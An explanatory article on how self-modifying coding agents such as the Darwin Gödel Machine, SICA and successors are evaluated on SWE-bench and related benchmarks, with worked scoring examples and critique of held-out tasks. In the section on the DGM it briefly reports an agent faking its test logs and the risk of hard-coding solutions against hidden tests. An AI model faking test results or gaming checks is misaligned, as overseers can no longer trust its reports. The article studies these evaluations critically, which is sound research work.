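# Benchmarks for self-modifying coding agents on repository-level tasks

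## Self-modifying agents and repository-level tasks

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and checks the result. The model only turns text into more text, so a layer of ordinary code around it, called the harness, sends it the prompt, runs the commands it writes, passes the output back and ends the session. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, prefer the word "scaffold" for this layer. A self-modifying coding agent edits its own harness and keeps the edit for later tasks. Researchers usually test an edit by running the new version on a benchmark, a fixed collection of software tasks with automatic checks, and comparing its score with the old version's, but they disagree about what a higher score shows.

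Harnesses range from simple to elaborate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began the self-modification experiments in *Darwin Gödel Machine* with an agent that had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files, and a single prompt containing the repository's location, the problem statement and the testing framework. Other harnesses add a code search tool, a memory of past repairs, a linter (a program that flags suspect code) or a second model call that reviews the first one's work. Because a harness is stored in files, an agent that can edit other repositories can also edit the one that holds its own harness, and the task is much the same. Most of these experiments leave the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) fixed, largely because training a model takes far more computation than rewriting a program.

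The idea of self-modifying agents is older than language models. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite raised its expected utility. Nobody can supply such a proof for a practical agent, so researchers test agents on benchmarks instead.

### The patch and the retained change

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of 108 methods, give a notation that keeps the moving parts separate. They write the agent at round t as

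Aₜ = (Sₜ, Hₜ, θₜ)

S stands for assets: memory, skills, tools and the context the model receives. H stands for architecture, meaning the control code, the order of the working steps and the division of labour if several agents cooperate. θ stands for the model's parameters. S and H together make up the harness in the usual broad sense, although Zhou and colleagues use the word for only one part of H.

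When the agent works on a task it produces a software artifact z, a trajectory τ (the record of its actions and of what it observed) and feedback f, such as test results. An update mechanism U turns this experience into a proposed new agent:

Ãₜ₊₁ = U(Aₜ, τₜ, fₜ)

The tilde marks a proposal. If the proposal passes the experimenters' acceptance rule, Aₜ₊₁ = Ãₜ₊₁ and the changed agent goes on to the next round. Otherwise, Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ and the agent stays unchanged.

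The artifact z is not part of A, and much confusion about self-improving agents comes from conflating the two. Suppose an agent has to fix a date-parsing bug and submits two patches that break other tests before submitting a correct one. The correct patch belongs to the repository under repair. It earns a point on the benchmark and has no further effect on the agent. Suppose the agent also adds an instruction to its own prompt to run the neighbouring test file before submitting. That instruction belongs to S and will influence every later task, including tasks where the neighbouring test file takes an hour to run. An agent can therefore produce a correct patch but retain a harmful change, and a failed attempt may contain a correct diagnosis worth keeping.

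Zhou and colleagues accordingly define improvement over later tasks and not over the task that prompted the change. With 𝒟 a distribution of tasks, B a common budget and s the score on task q, the expected gain is

ΔJₜ = E over q from 𝒟 of [ s(Aₜ₊₁, q; B) − s(Aₜ, q; B) ]

A passing patch at round t does not establish that ΔJₜ is above zero. ΔJₜ depends on the budget B as well as the tasks, so a higher score from a new version that uses three times the computation does not establish a gain either.

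AlphaEvolve searches over candidate algorithms and keeps the best. This improves the programs it writes but does not change the system that writes them, so under the same definition the search by itself counts as task solving rather than self-modification. Of the 108 methods in the survey, 51 mainly change assets, 43 mainly change architecture and 14 mainly change model parameters. Editing the harness is therefore more common than changing model parameters, and it also lets a reader open the files and see exactly what changed.

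### How one repository task is scored

A repository-level task gives the agent a whole codebase and a request, and grades the edited codebase by running tests. SWE-bench, which established this format, draws its tasks from merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project's maintainers reviewed and accepted) in popular open-source projects on GitHub. It keeps those that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), the agent receives the repository as it stood just before the merge, along with the issue's title and text. The evaluator withholds the human-written fix, known as the gold patch or reference patch, and the accompanying test patch.

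A task from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor in the same format, shows the procedure at work. The repository is vuls, an open-source vulnerability scanner, and the request is to make it list the applications installed on a Mac. Some applications have name fields that the scanner cannot read. For those, the instruction asks for the name of the enclosing folder with its .app extension removed. The agent searches the code, writes the feature, perhaps runs the existing tests, and stops. Its edits, saved as a patch, are its whole answer. The evaluator applies the patch to a copy of the repository, adds the hidden tests and runs two lists of them:

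- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new. One hidden vuls test supplies an application at /System/Applications/Sample.app with unreadable names and expects the scanner to report "Sample".
- Pass-to-pass tests succeed on the old code and must still succeed afterwards.

Both lists are necessary. An empty patch passes every pass-to-pass test, and a patch that fixes one function by breaking another could pass the fail-to-pass tests. A patch scores 1 if it passes every test on both lists and 0 otherwise. An agent that builds the entire vuls feature but reports "Sample.app" gets 0, the same as an agent that did nothing. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) write in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that two systems failed the task this way before the benchmark's engineers added the instruction's wording about the extension.

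Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. No finite set of tests can guarantee that every incorrect solution fails, and some tasks in the SWE-bench family have rejected correct solutions or accepted incorrect ones. As a minimum check, Dan and colleagues confirmed that the reference patch passes and the empty patch fails on every task in their release.

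The resolve rate is the share of tasks with verdict 1. When an agent gets one attempt at each task, the resolve rate is its pass@1. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a task that an agent solves half the time, the same agent has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@3 of 87.5%, so scores with different k are not comparable.

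The label can also hide the number of attempts. Brand and Denain point out that some harnesses generate several solutions internally and submit the one that looks best. The result is still reported as one submission per task, even though it took several times as much compute. A self-modifying agent can discover this trick, and whether that counts as an improvement depends on the budget B.

Single attempts are noisy too. Dan and colleagues ran three models under three harnesses on 642 tasks and measured what explained the variance in whether a task was solved. The task accounted for 32% of it, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. The remaining 65% was variation between runs that none of these explained. A large task set averages out much of this noise, but on a set of 50 tasks with a true resolve rate of 50%, the standard error of one run is about 7 points, larger than many of the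 gains a single harness edit could plausibly bring.

### The benchmarks and the room left on them

Five benchmarks recur in work on self-modifying agents. The SWE-bench family supplies three of them.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from twelve Python projects. The SWE-bench team and OpenAI built it by having human annotators check that each issue was clear, its tests were correct and the task was solvable. A task may require edits to several files, but most are small. The annotators estimated that 39% of the tasks would take an engineer who knew the code less than 15 minutes, and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. Brand and Denain report that the reference patches in these two groups change an average of 5 and 14 lines. SWE-bench Lite is an older and cheaper subset of SWE-bench, with 300 tasks chosen so that each reference fix changes only one file.

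SWE-Bench Pro is designed for longer tasks. Its public set has 731 tasks from 11 actively maintained repositories in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. The tasks include written requirements alongside the problem statement, and the reference solutions often span several files. Dan and colleagues revised that set into version 2, which has 642 tasks and a Hard split of 51. Of the three, only Pro regularly tests coordinated edits across a codebase.

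Polyglot comes from the developer of Aider, an open-source coding assistant, and covers C++, Rust, Python and other languages. The agent mostly writes a solution from scratch in a single file, although Zhang and colleagues note that it still has to look at other files to see what the solution needs. Polyglot's public leaderboard reports pass@2, where the agent sees the results of the real tests once between its two tries. Zhang and colleagues report pass@1 without showing the agent those results, which is a stricter measure than the leaderboard's.

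Terminal-Bench covers a broader range of tasks, including configuring networks, analysing data and calling web services as well as programming. Each task comes with its own container (an isolated, reproducible computing environment), a human-verified solution and a set of test cases. Many tasks involve no repository in the SWE-bench sense, and only some require edits across files. The benchmark also changes often. Version 2.1, released in May, fixes 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Version 4.0 dropped eight tasks, two of them because every class of the latest models solved them five times out of five. According to Snorkel AI's leaderboard page, *Agentic Coding*, that version has 66 tasks.

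Scores on most of these benchmarks are now close to the maximum. In June, R&D World (2026) compiled a table from AI companies' own documents, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 scores 95.5% on Verified, 80.3% on the first version of Pro and 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table omits Lite and Polyglot, which the leading companies now seldom use to present new models. Dan and colleagues measured 99.4% on version 2 of Pro for Anthropic's Opus 5, running in the company's own harness, Claude Code. The difference between 80% and 99% is due partly to better models and partly to better tasks, since version 2 repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks.

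| Benchmark | Tasks | Edits across files? | High score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Sometimes; most fixes are small | 95.5% (Mythos 5, June) |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | No | No recent frontier figure |
| SWE-Bench Pro, first version | 731 | Often | 80.3% (Mythos 5, June) |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 642 | Often | 99.4% (Opus 5) |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, Hard split | 51 | Often | 98.0% (Opus 5) |
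| Polyglot | 225 | Rarely | No recent frontier figure |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Depends on the task | 88.0% (Mythos 5, June) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Depends on the task | 70.6% (Sonnet 5.5, September) |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), which reports 10.3% for the preceding Sonnet model on the same test. Sonnet 5.5 is a mid-priced model and probably not the best on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Stronger models have appeared since, including the two announced in November in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so all of these numbers are better read as lower bounds on what current systems can do.

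Near-perfect scores leave little room to measure improvement in self-modification experiments. Opus 5 in Claude Code failed only four of the 642 tasks in Pro V2, so rewriting that harness could add at most 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from noise given the confidence interval of 98.4% to 99.8%. To measure a gain, experimenters need a weaker model, a simpler harness or harder tasks. Published work has mostly started from low scores. Zhou and colleagues list three systems that edit their own agent code or harness and began at 17.0%, 20.0% and 45.3% on subsets of Verified.

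Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a harder test that uses private code licensed from companies and includes work on billing, tax calculation and customer migration. The best of eight systems, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8%. The test has only ten tasks, so one unusual task can shift the result substantially, but the figure suggests that agents still have room to improve at software work even where public benchmarks no longer show it.

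How much a harness affects the score seems to depend on the model. In 2025 the effect was large. Brand and Denain cite GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rising from 23% to 33.2% on Verified with a change of harness, and Claude 3.7 from 62.3% to 70.2%. The version notes to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page record a significant rise in scores in February 2026, after the research institute simultaneously upgraded its harness, environments and token limits (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Dan and colleagues found much less variation on Pro V2. They tested three models with downloadable weights in three harnesses, one with a single shell tool and two with structured tools for reading, searching and editing. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. Token use varied more than scores,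 with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

Harnesses may still matter. Scores of 96% or 97% leave little room for differences to show, and all three harnesses were competently engineered by humans, without the gaps that a bare starting agent has. The comparison does suggest that a self-modifying agent with a strong model may be able to reduce its cost more easily than it can solve extra tasks, and a resolve rate would not measure those savings.

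### The loop, and the three roles of a task

Self-modifying coding agents differ in their details but share a basic cycle. The agent first attempts a batch of benchmark tasks and saves the logs. The agent, or another model call within the same system, then reads the logs of failed attempts and looks for a cause in the harness. For example, if several runs failed because the agent overwrote a long file to change one line and lost code in the process, it might write itself a request for a tool that replaces a given range of lines. It then opens its own repository and carries out the request as it would any other coding task. The edited program is the proposal Ã. The experimenters' script runs it on benchmark tasks, and the acceptance rule determines whether to keep or discard it. The cycle then starts again from a version that was kept.

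Systems differ in their acceptance rules for new versions. A strict rule keeps a new version only if it outscores its parent, while a loose rule keeps any version that still runs and can still edit code, because a mediocre version may have good descendants. Zhang and colleagues chose the loose rule for the Darwin Gödel Machine. A version's lineage is the chain of versions leading to it from the starting agent. In some systems, a separate program called a meta-agent does the editing and never changes. In a fully self-modifying system, the agent edits its own code, so a better editing tool is available for the next self-edit as well as for the next task.

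Test results drive nearly all of this. Zhou and colleagues went through their 108 methods to see what evidence each one used in building or choosing its updates, and found execution outcomes such as test verdicts in 99 of them. The same tasks that produce a final score can therefore also shape the agent on the way there, and a task can play three roles:

- An update task supplies the logs and feedback from which the agent proposes a change.
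- A selection task supplies the score that decides which version survives.
- An evaluation task supplies the score that the researchers publish.

Experimenters decide which benchmark tasks are used to propose changes, select changes, and evaluate the final agent. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a list of 500 tasks with no such roles assigned. If one task fills all three roles, the agent may have written a new tool in response to that task's log, been selected because the tool worked on that task, and then received credit for the same task in the final result. Held-out tasks are evaluation tasks that had no part in proposing or selecting changes. Keeping evaluation tasks out of the agent's logs is not enough to make them held-out, because choosing the best of many versions on a set of tasks also fits the agent to that set, even if no version ever read a log from it.

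Splitting a benchmark at random separates the groups less than it appears to. Nearly half of the tasks in Verified come from a single project, the web framework Django. If the 500 tasks are split at random, all three groups will contain Django tasks that share files, test conventions and typical fixes. An agent that learns how to run Django's test suite from its update tasks will then do better on the held-out tasks too. That gain is useful to a team that works on Django, but it is poor evidence of how the agent would do on any other repository. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend separating the groups by repository, date or type of defect.

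## The case that rising scores show self-improvement

The most optimistic reading of benchmark scores rests on the close similarity between repairing a web framework and repairing an agent's own harness. If SWE-bench measures how well an agent edits repositories, and the agent's harness is a repository, then an agent with a higher score should also be better at editing itself. Its next self-edit should be better than its last, and the gains should compound.

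Zhang and colleagues name this as a key assumption of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the system, presents it as a conclusion in a plain-language account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, writing that a better coding score "means it has also gotten better at improving itself".

The argument is specific to coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the DGM paper, gives the example of an agent scored on its poetry. Writing better poems would not make it better at rewriting its own code. In coding, the skill being scored overlaps with the skill of self-modification, although probably not completely, because an agent that improves itself must also work out why it failed and decide what to change.

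If rising scores show self-improvement, an agent that edits itself should eventually outperform one that depends on an unchanging editor, and later versions should break themselves less often. The changes should also help with other models and on tasks not used in the search. The DGM experiments offer some evidence on each of these predictions.

### How the DGM works

The DGM keeps an archive of agents, which starts with only the one with a shell tool and a file editor. In each iteration, the DGM picks a parent from the archive, has it produce one modified copy of itself, and scores the copy.

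The choice of parent is random but weighted. An agent with benchmark score α and n children that can still edit code has the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that have had few children. An agent at 50% with no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent at 20%. Once the stronger agent has nine working children its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be picked. Only an agent with a perfect score drops out, so a mediocre version always keeps some chance of having descendants.

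The DGM then diagnoses one of the parent's failures on the benchmark. It gives a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's log from the failed task, along with the parent's source code, the GitHub issue, the failed patch, the hidden tests and the test results. It instructs o1 to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, with nothing specific to that issue or repository, and to write the proposal as a GitHub issue. The parent then receives the proposal as an ordinary coding task, with its own codebase as the repository. In the SWE-bench run, the parent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both this task and the benchmark.

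In the diagnosis step, o1 and its prompt stay the same throughout the run. The evolving agent writes the code, but this fixed component decides what code to write, which *Hyperagents* describes as a bottleneck. A rising score can therefore show at most that the agent has become better at carrying out self-edits, which is only part of self-improvement.

The second concern is that the prompt used to generate advice about the agent's code includes the hidden tests. The tests influence that advice, though the agent never sees them while it works on a benchmark task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could raise its score by hard-coding solutions. They read logs and modifications and found no sign of this, although Sakana AI reports other cases in which an agent faked its test logs.

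Scoring happens in stages, because running 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350:

1. Every new agent attempts 10 tasks, which mainly shows whether it still works.
2. Agents that pass attempt 50 more.
3. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140, for a total of 200.

Any child that still works joins the archive, whatever its score. The rules for selection, scoring and admission are outside the agent's reach.

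### What 80 iterations produced

The SWE-bench run had 80 iterations, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, where the agents solved tasks with OpenAI's smaller o3-mini, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

These results date from 2025, and the absolute scores are outdated, since the best models of mid-2026 solve over 95% of Verified. The size of the change with the model held fixed is still interesting. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same Claude model. In two weeks, the DGM had gone from a crude harness to about the level of a good human-designed one, without passing it. On Polyglot, it started below Aider and finished well above it.

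Zhang and colleagues print the code, so the changes are easy to follow. At the start, the file editor could only show or overwrite a whole file. One self-edit let the agent view a chosen range of lines. A later one replaced overwriting with string replacement, which changes a passage only if the exact text occurs once in the file and otherwise returns an error. Another added a check that made the agent start again if its final patch was empty or changed only tests, up to three attempts in all. Another summarised the older part of a conversation once the conversation became too long for the model. The best agent also generated several candidate patches and used a further model call to choose among them.

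These changes would not surprise a professional developer of coding agents, which supports the optimistic view. String replacement is useful in nearly any repository, including the agent's own, and does not depend on particular benchmark tasks. The retries and multiple candidates are harder to interpret because they raise the score partly by using more computation on each task.

The best agent's lineage includes versions from iterations 4 and 56 that scored lower than their parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have eliminated these versions and all their descendants, including the best agent.

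### What happened without self-editing or the archive

A rising score alone cannot show that self-editing matters, because a fixed program that proposed harness changes and kept the good ones might do just as well. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a version in which the original agent made every modification, including those to later agents, so a better harness never led to a better editor. A second version had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. A third kept the archive but always modified the highest-scoring agent.

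| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, search subset | Children that could still edit code (SWE-bench) | Cost of SWE-bench run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% | about $22,000 |
| Fixed meta-agent | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% | about $10,000 |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% | about $10,000 |
| Always the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | – | – |

The fixed meta-agent is the most informative comparison. It raised the score from 20.0% to 39.0%, so any competent search over harnesses seems able to achieve about 19 of the DGM's 30-point gain. The remaining 11 points, a substantial amount, are the best estimate of what self-editing added.

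The share of child agents that can still edit code is closer to a direct measure of self-editing skill. In the full DGM, 41 of 80 self-edits produced such an agent, compared with 26 of 80 with the fixed meta-agent. We would expect this if better coding agents make safer changes to themselves. However, the two runs were also modifying different programs, and some harnesses may be easier to modify without damage, so the comparison is not a clean test.

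The version without an archive edited itself but gained only three points, so self-editing alone evidently did not work in this setting. When a bad edit weakened the agent, the weakened agent had to make the next edit, with no earlier version to return to. Damage can compound in this way, just as gains should, because an agent's skill at editing itself is linked to its coding skill.

The 11 points are best treated as a rough figure, because they come from one SWE-bench run of each version. The versions also ran for the same number of iterations, but the full DGM cost more than twice as much. Much of the extra cost probably comes from the scoring rule, which gives stronger agents more tasks to attempt. An agent had to score over 40% on the first 60 tasks to be tested on the full 200, so the weaker versions' scores may be based on fewer tasks.

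The evidence on Polyglot is somewhat firmer. Three runs of the full DGM gave a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a ten-point gap is hard to attribute to chance unless the fixed version varies much more. *Hyperagents* adds five runs of a modified DGM in which the agent could also rewrite the step that decides what to change. The median score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the search tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The basic result therefore holds across repeated runs and a different design. Letting the agent rewrite the decision step did not produce a higher coding score than the original DGM's, which suggests that, at least in coding, this step did not limit progress over 80 iterations.

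### Which tasks were held out

The 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified is not a held-out score, because all 200 tasks behind it also helped to select agents. Sixty of them supplied failure logs and helped to choose parents. The other 140 had a smaller role, helping to determine which of the leading agents was best. Under the published algorithm, their logs could also have reached the diagnosis step whenever the DGM picked one of those leading agents as a parent. The remaining 300 tasks in Verified were not used in the search or the reported score.

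The 200 tasks are also a narrow sample. The paper's appendix lists 153 from Django, 25 from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and 22 from Astropy (an astronomy library). The 60 search tasks come only from Django and Sphinx, so Astropy is the only project in the final score that the first two stages had not covered.

The full Polyglot score is better evidence, because most of the benchmark's 225 tasks were new to the agent. The best agent solved 19 of the 50 tasks in the main search subset (38%) and 69 tasks in the whole benchmark (30.7%). If it solved the same 19 in both evaluations, it solved 50 of the other 175, or about 29%. That is lower than its score on the search subset, but about twice the starting agent's 14%, calculated the same way.

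To separate the test tasks completely from those used during evolution, Zhang and colleagues tested each run's best agent on the benchmark it had never seen. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the agent that had evolved on Polyglot itself. This is probably the strongest single result in the paper, because an agent that had never attempted a Polyglot task achieved nearly the whole Polyglot gain. It is difficult to see how memorised details of Django could have helped with small exercises in Rust or C++.

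Transfer in the other direction, from small exercises to repositories, was much weaker. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. On 200 tasks that is nine more solutions, not much more than chance variation between runs could produce. The two runs also used different models, which could account for some of the difference in transfer.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the Polyglot search on Python tasks alone. The resulting agent was slightly better at Python and somewhat worse at other languages than the agent from the all-language run. It still clearly beat both the starting agent and Aider in those other languages, which the search had not included.

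### What carried over to other models

In another set of tests, the harness stayed the same and the model changed. On the 200 SWE-bench tasks, o3-mini solved 23.0% in the starting harness and 33.0% in the evolved one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 19.0% to 59.5%. These results count against the idea that the DGM had merely adapted to the quirks of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they cannot rule out adaptation to the tasks, which were not new.

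The Claude 3.7 gain looks large mainly because the starting score was so low. In human-built harnesses, the model scored between 62% and 70% on the whole of Verified. In the starting harness it scored only 19.0%, no better than its predecessor had, which suggests that the harness kept it from using most of its ability. The evolved harness removed that obstacle, which is a real and useful improvement, but it does not mean that a similar search would add 40 points to a harness that already worked well.

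On Polyglot, the gains hardly transferred between models. The harness that had doubled o3-mini's score raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%, about three extra tasks out of 225 in each case. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence of generality, but it seems more likely that the Polyglot run mostly corrected difficulties that o3-mini had and the Claude models did not.

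### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison) describes SICA, another 2025 system, whose search is simpler than the DGM's. SICA also keeps past agents and their results, but the best agent so far always makes the next modification. It looks through the archive, picks an improvement and writes it, without instructions from a separate model. In this respect SICA is more fully self-modifying than the DGM.

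"Best" here does not mean the highest resolve rate. Robeyns and colleagues rank agents by a utility function that also rewards low cost and speed:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 s))

After 300 seconds the system stops the agent and halves its utility for that task. An agent that solves a task in two minutes for $2 gets 0.85. An agent that gives up immediately and spends nothing gets 0.5, the same as one that solves the task but uses all the time and money allowed. The search therefore selected for speed and low cost as well as capability.

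The coding run had 15 iterations and cost about $7,000. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of the work and o3-mini in a helper agent for reasoning. Each version attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and two sets of exercises that the agent had put together at the researchers' prompting. One set covered editing files, and the other covered finding where a codebase defines a given symbol. The SWE-bench score rose from 17% to a peak of 53% at iteration 14, and ended at 51%. The other scores changed much less, with LiveCodeBench going from 65% to 71% and symbol finding from 35% to 40%. A separate run on reasoning questions gained little.

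The SWE-bench score fluctuated widely as it rose, reaching 47% at iteration 9, falling to 27% at iteration 13 and jumping to 53% one iteration later. The score is based on only 50 tasks, so the 53% is best read as the high point of a noisy series. But the overall rise is too large to be noise, since none of the first four versions scored above 22% and most of the last seven scored above 43%.

None of the 50 tasks was held out, since the same tasks were used to guide the changes, help choose the best agent and calculate the published score. A second reason to be careful with the starting figure of 17% is that the five-minute limit probably lowered the early scores, as Robeyns and colleagues explain. They attribute much of the initial improvement to faster file editing and lower cost. The first agent could only overwrite whole files, which is slow, while later agents wrote themselves tools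 that changed selected lines. With a longer time limit, the first agent might have scored higher and the gain might have been smaller.

SICA supports the optimistic view in one respect. Its agents chose their own improvements, and these were much the same as the DGM's, especially a more precise way to edit files, which an agent needs when it next works on its own code.

### Tools that last for one task

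Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) dropped the search over versions in *Live-SWE-agent*. Their agent starts from mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines that gives the model only a shell. The prompt invites the model to write its own tools as scripts, and a short message after each step reminds it to consider whether a new tool would help. For one task involving a library-catalogue format, the agent wrote a program that printed the binary records in readable form. The tools do not persist after a task ends, so this is not a self-modifying agent in the full sense.

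On all 500 Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.6% in the plain harness and 75.4% with tool-making, while the average cost per task rose from $0.56 to $0.68. Three other models gained between 3.2 and 3.4 points. These gains are smaller than the DGM's but easier to trust in one way, because nobody had picked the best of dozens of versions by testing them on the same tasks.

The benefit depended on the model. On a subset of 50 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 62% to 76% when it could make tools, while that of GPT-5-Nano, a very small OpenAI model, fell from 44% to 14%. Xia and colleagues found that GPT-5-Nano misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Models that are better at coding do seem to be better at writing useful tools for themselves, as the optimistic view requires. But Live-SWE-agent starts every task from the same bare harness, so it provides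 no evidence that improvements accumulate.

### Later searches with stronger models

Two systems from 2026 return to the DGM's approach. In the DGM, a useful tool on one branch is not available to any other branch. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), two parents at a time pool their past modifications, logs and test results, and each produces a child with access to the whole pool. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 71.0%, while a DGM-style search that produced the same number of agents reached 56.7%.

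The 51-point rise does not measure self-improvement, because the model changed during the run. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, until iteration 20 and then switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the remaining ten. Sonnet 4.5 already scores 70.6% in the 100-line harness that Xia and colleagues started from, which gives the model a shell and a short prompt. The evolved agent scored about the same after a search that cost about $13,000.

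The comparison with the DGM-style search is fairer, since both searches followed the same schedule of models, but the two scores apparently come from different sets of tasks. The 56.7% score matches 34 tasks out of 60 but no whole number out of 500, and the 71.0% score matches 355 out of 500 but no whole number out of 60. Weng and colleagues also compared the fifth-best agent from each search, at 58.3% and 45.0%. Both figures fit a 60-task set, and the gap between them is similar to the gap between the first two scores, so sharing experience probably did help.

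*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) offers the best recent evidence that rising scores show self-improvement. Its system sometimes edits an agent in response to a single failure, as the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) does. At other times it compares the agent's attempts at two different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task, to distinguish a general weakness in the harness from a one-off failure on one problem. The agents had no access to hidden tests or test results during the search, which removes one of the main doubts about the DGM.

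With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model with downloadable weights, the new method raised the score on 60 Verified tasks from 68.3% (41 tasks) to 78.3% (47 tasks). The Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier system that judges agents by their descendants, reached 73.3% (44 tasks) from the same start with the same number of evaluations. Both gains amount to only a few tasks.

The models and tasks behind the published results differ too much for the scores to be read as a steady climb. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), for example, lists the scores of SICA, the DGM and two successors within a few lines, which can make them look like one.

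| System | Model | Tasks behind the final score | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some o3-mini | 50, all used in the search | 17% | 51% (peak 53%) |
| DGM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200, including the 60 search tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Live-SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 500, no search over versions | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | apparently 500, including the search tasks | 20.0% | 71.0% |
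| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60, all used in the search | 68.3% | 78.3% |

The transfer tests in Liu and colleagues are stronger evidence than the ten-point gain. They ran an agent that had evolved only on Polyglot, without further changes, on subsets of two repository-level benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro it scored 26.7%, against 16.7% for the starting agent. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers repositories in languages other than Python, it scored 55.0% against 41.7%. The DGM's gains had mostly failed to transfer in this direction, from Polyglot to repository-level tasks. The agent from the Huxley-Gödel search had also improved a great deal on Polyglot, but it fell to 13.3% on Pro and gained less than two points on Multilingual. Both searches used the same starting agent, tasks and model, but only Liu and colleagues' search produced an agent that was clearly better at working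 on repositories.

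## The case for scoring an agent by its successors

An agent can be good at fixing bugs in Django but poor at improving itself. The DGM run contained a hint of this, because its best agent descended from two versions that scored lower than their parents. Researchers who doubt that the two skills go together have proposed judging an agent by its descendants.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) built HGM, a search based on this idea. They call an agent's capacity to give rise to better agents its metaproductivity, and they argue that benchmark scores are a poor measure of it. They borrow the term "clade" from biology, where it means an ancestor together with all its descendants. In a search tree, an agent's clade is the agent itself and every agent descended from it.

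### Clade metaproductivity

The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent a is the score we should expect from the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[ max over a′ in C(a) of U(a′) ]

C(a) is the clade of a when the search budget runs out, and U(a′) is the share of tasks that a′ solves. The formula assumes that the search can identify the best agent at the end. CMP also depends on the search, since a branch that is never expanded again produces no more agents.

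Nobody can observe CMP while the search is still running, so HGM estimates it by pooling every test result in the clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tasks passed in a's clade / tasks attempted in a's clade

Suppose a starting agent R has two children, A and B, and each has two children. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Agent | Parent | Passed / attempted | Own score | Clade total | Estimated CMP |
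|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 4 / 10 | 40% | 59 / 110 | 54% |
| A | R | 12 / 20 | 60% | 19 / 40 | 48% |
| A1 | A | 4 / 10 | 40% | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| A2 | A | 3 / 10 | 30% | 3 / 10 | 30% |
| B | R | 9 / 20 | 45% | 36 / 60 | 60% |
| B1 | B | 13 / 20 | 65% | 13 / 20 | 65% |
| B2 | B | 14 / 20 | 70% | 14 / 20 | 70% |

A's own score is 15 points higher than B's, and the DGM's weighting would make A about twice as likely as B to be the next parent. But both of A's children are worse than A, and both of B's are better than B. The pooled estimate puts B ahead, at 60% to A's 48%.

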